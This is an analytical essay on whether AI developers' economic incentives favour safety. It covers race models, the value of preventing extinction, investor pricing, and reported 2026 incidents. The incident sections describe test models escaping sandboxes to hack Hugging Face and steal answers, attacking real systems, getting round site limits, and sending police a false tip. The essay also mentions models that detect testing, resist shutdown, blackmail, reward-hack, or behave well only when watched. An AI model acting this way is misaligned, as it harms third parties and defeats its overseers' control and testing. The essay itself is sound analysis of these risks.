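Even if insurers cover little of the risk, AI developers have commercial reasons to make their models safe. Polinsky and Shavell argue that customers punish unsafe products, and this applies to chatbots as well as to painkillers. A bank won't pay for a chatbot that insults its customers or gives out their account details, and a developer with billions of dollars in sales has a lot to lose from a scandal.

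Much safety work also makes a model more useful. For example, developers reduce insults and bad advice by training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger without this training. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) argues that a developer can profit from safety even if it never pays for an accident, because business customers will pay more for a safer model.

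Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies have the same incentives to be careful as other companies, from customers, lawsuits and regulators, but that these appear weaker than in other industries and might fall short. Customers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, and some of the harm falls on people who never use it. Being careful also takes time, which is expensive if the first company to launch wins the market.

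They acknowledged that being first may not matter much, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is enough to catch up, companies have less reason to cut corners. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, which they considered a worst case because many employees care about the effects of their work. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that market failures weaken developers' incentives and that competition intensifies the trade-off between speed and safety.

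### When customers pay for a model's mistakes

In Tsoy's economic model, one developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. These might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice, which leads to fines and damages the agencies' reputations. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can then do more safety training themselves before they compete for customers.

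An agency's cost for each booking is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained chatbot and b measures how expensive its mistakes are. The developer uses n examples in its safety training and the agency adds k of its own. The developer's examples are less relevant to travel, so ρ is less than 1. A larger β means that mistakes fall faster as training increases.

If each example costs the agency λ, and A is the amount of profit it loses when its cost per booking rises by one unit, it wants total training of

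(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

It adds enough examples to reach this level, or none if the developer has already reached it.

Competition makes A larger than it would be if the agencies maximised their joint profit. An agency that reduces its chatbot's mistakes has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, and it ignores their losses. If five agencies offer trips with a similarity of 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, and β is 1, each agency wants about 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximise their joint profit.

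More competitors don't necessarily make chatbots safer. When the number of agencies rises from two to five in this example, each one sells less and wants about 20% less training. Joint profit is also a low standard, because it leaves out harm the agencies don't pay for. In an extension of the model, Tsoy adds uncompensated harm to consumers. Five agencies then do too little training if their chatbots' mistakes cost consumers more than about 22 cents for every dollar those mistakes cost the agencies, assuming enough training could prevent all of this harm.

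The developer tends to do too little training because it receives only part of the benefit. If it charges a flat subscription, gets half of the gain from each deal, and ρ is 0.5, it uses only a quarter of the examples that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies are also training the chatbot, they make up the difference, so the chatbot ends up just as safe but at a higher cost. Moving liability from the agencies to the developer would change nothing, because the developer would raise its fees to cover the liability. Adding liability for harm that nobody currently pays for could increase safety if training can prevent most of that harm.

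Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The model applies to mistakes that happen often, grow with use and cost the customer money, so better-informed or more demanding customers can help prevent them.

### When the first company wins

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

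A simpler example with invented numbers shows how such a race works. Suppose N equal companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion. Company i puts a share xᵢ of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is xᵢ/X, where X is the sum of all the companies' shares. If it wins, the chance that its system causes a catastrophe is xᵢ. A catastrophe destroys the prize and costs every company $100 billion, whichever company caused it. In units of $100 billion, company i therefore expects to earn

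(xᵢ/X)(1 − xᵢ) − (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²)/X.

The first term is its chance of winning safely, and the second is the chance that anyone causes a catastrophe. If each company chooses its best response to the others, they all put the same share into speed:

x = (N − 1)/(3N − 1).

| Companies | Chance of a catastrophe | What each company expects to earn | What it would expect if it alone dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
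| 1 | 0% | $100bn | $0 |
| 2 | 20% | $20bn | −$20bn |
| 3 | 25% | $0 | −$25bn |
| 5 | 29% | −$14bn | −$29bn |
| 10 | 31% | −$24bn | −$31bn |

In this example, a single company has no reason to hurry, but each additional competitor makes the others hurry more. With more than three companies, all expect to lose money, yet none wants to drop out, because a company that did would give up its chance of the prize and still suffer from a rival's catastrophe.

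Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find both effects in their more general model. They also find that giving every company more resources makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few competitors but more likely when there are many. According to Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the researchers see merit in a cautious public AI project and in limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

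The effect of adding competitors depends on the details of the race. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three, the danger arises once there are two competitors, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. Having a rival is dangerous in both models, but they differ on whether five rivals are worse than one.

### Why the models disagree

In Tsoy's model, safety is a competitive advantage because a business with a safer chatbot wins customers from its rivals. In the race model, it is a disadvantage because a company that spends more on safety is less likely to finish first.

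The models also differ in their assumptions about who is harmed by a failure. A travel agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes, so it saves money by preventing them. A company in the AGI race may suffer from a catastrophe that its own safety spending could not have prevented, because a rival caused it.

Both economic models could describe the same developer. It might work hard to stop its AI model from giving bad legal advice, which customers would notice within days, while neglecting a small chance that a future model escapes its control. How much this neglect matters depends on whether the same work addresses both problems. A model that reliably follows instructions may also be less likely to resist being shut down, in which case customers are paying for some protection against a catastrophe. But customers can reward only the behaviour they see. If training teaches a model to behave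 well only when people are checking, customers will be satisfied even though the developer could still lose control of it.

### How much would prevention be worth?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what society should pay to make human extinction less likely. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones's main calculation counts only people already alive.

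In the model, people have income y and spend x of it on reducing the risk. They choose x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV,

where u is the benefit they get from consuming the rest, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, and βV is the value today of their future lives. As in Shavell's model of accidents, extra spending brings diminishing returns.

| Assumption | Main value |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1%, once, after ten years |
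| Share of this risk that spending could remove | Half |
| Effect of spending a whole year's GDP | Removes half of the removable risk |
| Value of a person's remaining life | 180 years of average consumption |

With these values, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, and Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount averaged slightly more than 8%. It was zero in about a third of the simulations because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

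The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind it. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about 1.6 years of GDP, but Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. Jones's equations seem to set the cost of a ten-year programme against a value of life measured in single years of income. If so, the chance of extinction would have to be ten times as high, or 10%, to justify spending 15.8% of GDP, and no spending would be worthwhile if the chance were below about 2.4%.

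Many experts' estimates of the risk are still high enough to justify large spending under these corrected figures. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The 2.4% threshold also assumes, pessimistically, that spending 1% of GDP for a year, or about $310 billion, would remove only 0.7% of the removable risk. If it removed 5%, the spending would be worth about three times its cost even with a 1% chance of extinction.

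Actual spending is far lower. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and recommends at least 1% of GDP. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes AI safety spending as close to 0% of GDP and tiny even compared with the AI industry's research budget. The exact total is hard to calculate because much safety work is also product development, but even $3 billion a year would be about 0.01% of American GDP, a hundredth of Jones's minimum.

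### Is a developer's own survival enough?

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also destroy the company that caused it, which gives a developer some reason to be careful, but the company's own loss would be a tiny part of the total. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the shareholders' financial loss would be about 0.03% of that. Halving a 1% risk would be worth $5 billion to the company and $17 trillion to Americans as a whole. The company's executives would also die, but each would have only their own life to weigh against the profits from going ahead.

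Self-preservation can still be enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If either company's technology gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profits grow with its own progress at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

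Starting level with safety research, the companies do better by both keeping pace with it than by both racing ahead if the yearly rate of disaster from racing, λ, is at least

(1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20%, and safety research advances at half of top speed. The threshold is then a 5% risk of disaster a year. If the risk is lower than that, both companies would rather race than make a binding agreement to slow down. A risk of 5% a year adds up to a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. The companies would accept that chance because they count only their own lost profits.

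In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies race when the danger is low. When it is high enough, racing forever is no longer a stable outcome, and each company has reason to hold back. In between, either outcome is possible, and a company will slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same. Slowing down is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress, because one could build a large lead before the other noticed. The companies in the model know how dangerous their technology is, but real managers who underestimate a high risk might race when an accurate estimate would have stopped them.

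*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons developers might race despite the danger to themselves: each counts only its own share of the harm, and they compete for a prize. The paper measures danger by cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the main example, three developers acting together would accept a month's delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. If each counts only its own third of the harm, the required cut rises to 0.0075, and competition for the prize raises it to 0.083. As a result, the developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe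 would fall from 75% to 4%.

Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that each developer would devote half its computing power to research. The example therefore isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is or how strongly real developers compete. In the example, ending the competition for the prize would close more than 90% of the gap between the 75% and 4% chances of catastrophe. Gan's figures imply that making each developer count the harm to all three, with the competition still in place, would close roughly 60% of it. The effects overlap because a developer that ignores most of the harm also gives the prize more weight.

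A developer may also believe that stopping would not prevent a catastrophe because a rival would cause it anyway. Jones says AI companies reason that they should stay in the race because "maybe I'm safer than the other people". Suppose a developer thinks its own system would have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 6% chance. If one of the two is certain to build such a system, the developer can believe that winning the race makes everyone safer. But if three developers each believe they are the safest, at least two are wrong. Racing may also leave the winner less time to make its system safe.

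Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects that description. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if they knew their rivals would slow down, but in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, reliable proof that a rival had slowed down could be enough to stop the race.

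Some developers' leaders say they are in the second position. *Racing to Ruin* quotes leaders of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as saying they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". A company can say this without giving anything up, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that a company could profit from rules that slow everyone down, so a developer that calls for regulation while racing may be sincere.

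A developer could also slow down first and hope the others follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a rule that applies to all developers. In September 2026, six large AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI, so each company still gains as much from speeding up as before.

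## Have AI developers and their investors priced the risks so far?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Before the sale, American law required it to describe its main risks to investors in a prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks took up nearly a third of the 335-page filing. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, had listed its risks in 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

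Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. They might also notice when somebody is testing them, which limits what the tests can reveal, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports from an earlier draft.

Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be too small to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review quotes its warning of "potentially significant uninsured losses". Anthropic also said that a serious accident at any developer could hurt Anthropic's business by provoking a public backlash and new regulation.

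Anthropic's leaders therefore know that the danger exists. But the published extracts describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is or how much harm it would do. A prospectus is also weak evidence of what managers believe, because shareholders may sue over a risk the company left out but rarely over one it exaggerated. Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating the control of its models as a mostly ordinary problem.

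Some employees have been more specific. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, warned in September 2026 that AI agents acting against people's intentions could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. That is about the size of the $500 billion disaster in the earlier example, but a full estimate would also need a probability.

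### Surprises during testing

By the time Amodei wrote this, AI models had already broken into real companies' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off and no direct access to the internet. The models found a way online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

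OpenAI had tried to isolate the models because it knew they might be dangerous. Its mistake was to trust the barrier even though it had received warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to the models' unusual behaviour. They decided that the test could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen models going online without permission. OpenAI acknowledged in hindsight that these signals could have led it to respond sooner. The important alert was probably harder to recognise in June, because security teams see many false alarms.

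OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude models had reached the internet. The models had attacked real systems as early as April, in tests built by an outside partner. Their instructions told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million records, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

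In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had mostly relied on a single layer of defence and had not watched outside tests closely enough. It also blamed two faults in the models: they may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models, but had not prepared for what they could lead to when a test environment was badly sealed.

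Anthropic reported further cases in October, which it considered much less serious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real government forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and accessed public data without paying the usual fee. One model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it misled nobody, but the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

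| Incident | First sign or action | When the company responded | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Late May | July | About two months |
| Claude models attack real systems during tests | April | 23 July | About three months |
| Claude model sends a false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

Both AI developers changed a great deal after these incidents. These changes suggest, by Kamiya and colleagues' reasoning, that the developers had underestimated the risk, although public pressure also gave them a reason to act. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of models acting against human intentions from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Its newer models were more capable, so the danger itself may have grown.

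Anthropic's quick reaction to OpenAI's disclosure is more encouraging. Anthropic began looking for its own failures two days after OpenAI announced the breach, whereas United Airlines' 1974 warning never reached TWA.

### What have developers had to pay?

OpenAI has reported that the Hugging Face breach mainly caused delays. The company introduced controls that slowed its research, and it postponed its Astra model. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states asked it to preserve documents, so legal penalties may follow.

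Lawsuits over harm to users began earlier. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month, and Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' cases on undisclosed terms.

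Journalists and lawmakers were also pressing the companies, so the lawsuits may not have caused the changes. But the pattern fits the earlier prediction that companies respond most to visible harm to their own users. The families knew which chatbot their children had used and could show a court the conversations, but a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack might never find out which model the attackers used.

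The largest known settlement, Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment to authors, was over pirated books. It shows that courts can make a developer pay a large sum, but it gives the company no particular reason to prevent a dangerous failure.

### What can a high share price reveal?

The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The price rose 17% on the first day of trading, 19 November, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. According to Fortune (December 2026), the shares fell below $83 within a week but were about 45% above that price by 4 December.

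Investors had read 93 pages of risks and still wanted the shares. They may have thought a catastrophe unlikely or expected other people to bear most of the cost. The share price is consistent with either explanation.

Suppose investors believe that the company has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm and would have to pay for all of it. The expected cost is $500 million a year. Discounted at 7% a year forever, that comes to about $7 billion, or 0.4% of the company's $1.75 trillion valuation. The shares fell by more than 14% between the close of their first day and their low the following week, so nobody could detect a 0.4% difference in the price.

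Growth forecasts affect valuations far more than these risks do. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. An event study of the summer's incidents would have partly separated the effect of risk from that of growth, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time.

Anthropic's wealth makes it less judgment-proof than the $50 billion company in the earlier example. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But victims couldn't count on the other $1.6 trillion of its market value, which depends on future profits that a disaster might destroy. Anthropic has also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, so its suppliers would compete with victims for whatever was left.

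Anthropic's bonds are slightly better evidence of whether investors fear ruin, because bondholders lose money if the company collapses but don't share in its largest gains. Mowshowitz reports that some of Anthropic's riskier debt pays about 8.5% a year. If safe debt paid 4.5%, the extra four percentage points would compensate bondholders for a 4% yearly chance of losing everything. That 4% would include every cause, such as a price war or a fall in demand, and a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe would account for only a tenth of a percentage point.

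Mowshowitz points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and its bonds will "perform identically". An investor choosing between them, or between Anthropic and a supermarket chain, therefore has no reason to take the risk of extinction into account.

### Looking for catastrophe in interest rates

Extinction would end the payoff from every investment at once, so it should affect how willing people are to save at all. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save. So do people who expect AI to make them much richer. In both cases borrowers would have to offer a higher interest rate to attract savings. In a standard model, the rate after inflation is

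r = ρ + δ + γg.

Here ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1, and people expect 2% annual growth and no extinction. The interest rate is then 3%. If they come to believe that AI has a 50% chance of ending humanity within thirty years, δ is about 2.3% and the rate rises to 5.3%. If they instead expect 10% annual growth and no extinction, the rate rises to 11%.

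When the three economists first published the argument in 2023, long-term interest rates were far too low to fit either belief, so the economists concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity soon.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or became less worried or hopeful about extreme outcomes. The study covers few releases, and other news also moves bond yields.

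Low interest rates could also mean that markets have ignored the risk. Traders who think a company's shares are mispriced can buy or sell them and profit later. But someone who correctly predicts extinction can benefit only by borrowing money and spending it beforehand, and few people can borrow enough to move the market. Ageing populations and government debt also affect long-term rates.

The method also can't detect smaller catastrophes. A $500 billion disaster would be enormous for the people it hurt, but it would cost less than half a percent of one year's world output, which is too little to change how much the world saves.

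### Safety work that cost the developers something

Anthropic had begun spending more on safety before the summer's incidents. It trains models partly by setting them tasks and rewarding success, but some tasks can accidentally reward cheating. By spring 2026, its staff were creating tasks faster than they could check them. In April the company stopped all changes to its main set of tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those tasks for problems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

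This was similar to Microsoft's pause in 2002, but Anthropic acted before any of the incidents became public. A later experiment suggests that the work was useful. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks, then put it in simulations that resembled that summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less. Because the experiment used a high concentration of flawed tasks, it probably exaggerates the benefit of removing a few from a larger mix.

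After the July incidents, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It had resumed most of that training by the end of August and restarted its hacking tests with new monitoring. After the October report, it cut off live internet access in all its internal tests. OpenAI held back a new model in late September because the model had done badly in safety tests, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping development.

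Some insiders thought this was too little. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson worried mainly about ordinary safety failures, not extinction. Robinson's job let him see the evidence up close, but people who resign in protest are unlikely to hold typical views.

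Developers publish so little about their spending that their total effort is hard to judge. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending. The company has separately said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July. Even a complete figure would not show whether the company was spending enough.

### Promises that depended on competitors

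In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise that could have been very expensive. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to slow down or stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough. The third version removed the commitment to do this even if other developers didn't. Anthropic instead publishes regular risk reports and a plan for future safety work, and lists precautions it thinks the whole industry should take.

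Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (itbb, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*). The argument is that if a careful company stopped, less careful ones would take the lead. The research organisation GovAI largely accepted this argument and found that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguards already in place. It also warned that many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's.

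In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. OpenAI had made its own policy more flexible in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

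Kaplan's explanation matches the economic models of a race and suggests that voluntary promises are weakest when competition is most intense. Anthropic may have been right that stopping while others continued would not help, but if so, customers and governments have less reason to rely on any developer's promises.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's estimates

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has provided one of the few independent checks on a developer's beliefs about risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting in ways people did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's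 safeguards or training.

That affects how long the estimate will hold. A dam that is safe because the river is low, rather than because the dam is strong, needs someone to keep watching the river. Anthropic's models were becoming more capable, and the METR reviewers were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

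In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed parts of the text, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much greater access for two documents it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. From METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

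Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Nuclear companies made a similar trade when they kept INPO's inspection reports confidential, but a government regulator also inspected their plants and could close them.

### Are developers' calls to slow down sincere?

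The same METR assessment found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. While METR was working on the assessment, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He also blamed commercial incentives for making the risks worse.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, governments would seek a wider international agreement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation.

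Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and that OpenAI also agreed to admit outside evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

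Some critics saw the essay as publicity for Anthropic's share offering. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that they have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously powerful. A common speed limit could also protect the companies already ahead. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, pointed to its enormous spending on computing power and to a draft federal law it had shared with Congress, which would have overridden many state AI laws. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and thought it might be no better than passing no law.

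Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, and he thinks the delay gave up much of a several-month lead. Its safeguards against biological weapons also block some legitimate research, and competitors use this as a selling point. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepts that such choices were expensive, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them on the company.

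These sacrifices are better evidence than an essay that Anthropic's concern is sincere, and they make it hard to dismiss that concern as pure marketing. They don't show that the company would accept a slowdown if it had to bear the whole cost. Anthropic has agreed to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but it wants everyone to slow down together. A company that feared a catastrophe and also wanted to protect its lead would do the same.

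### Who should be liable?

Developers' positions on liability are another test of their sincerity. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety plans and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued for federal rules instead. Anthropic asked lawmakers to rely less on enforcement before harm occurred and more on holding careless companies liable afterwards. After the bill was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

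California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not give accident victims a new right to sue. Anthropic supported it, and Amodei says the company wanted a stronger version.

The two companies disagreed more sharply in 2026 over a proposed Illinois law, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed, according to an April report in Wired. The bill would have protected developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could then owe its victims nothing for a $500 billion accident caused by ordinary carelessness, and a safeguard worth $250 million a year to society would save the company nothing in damages.
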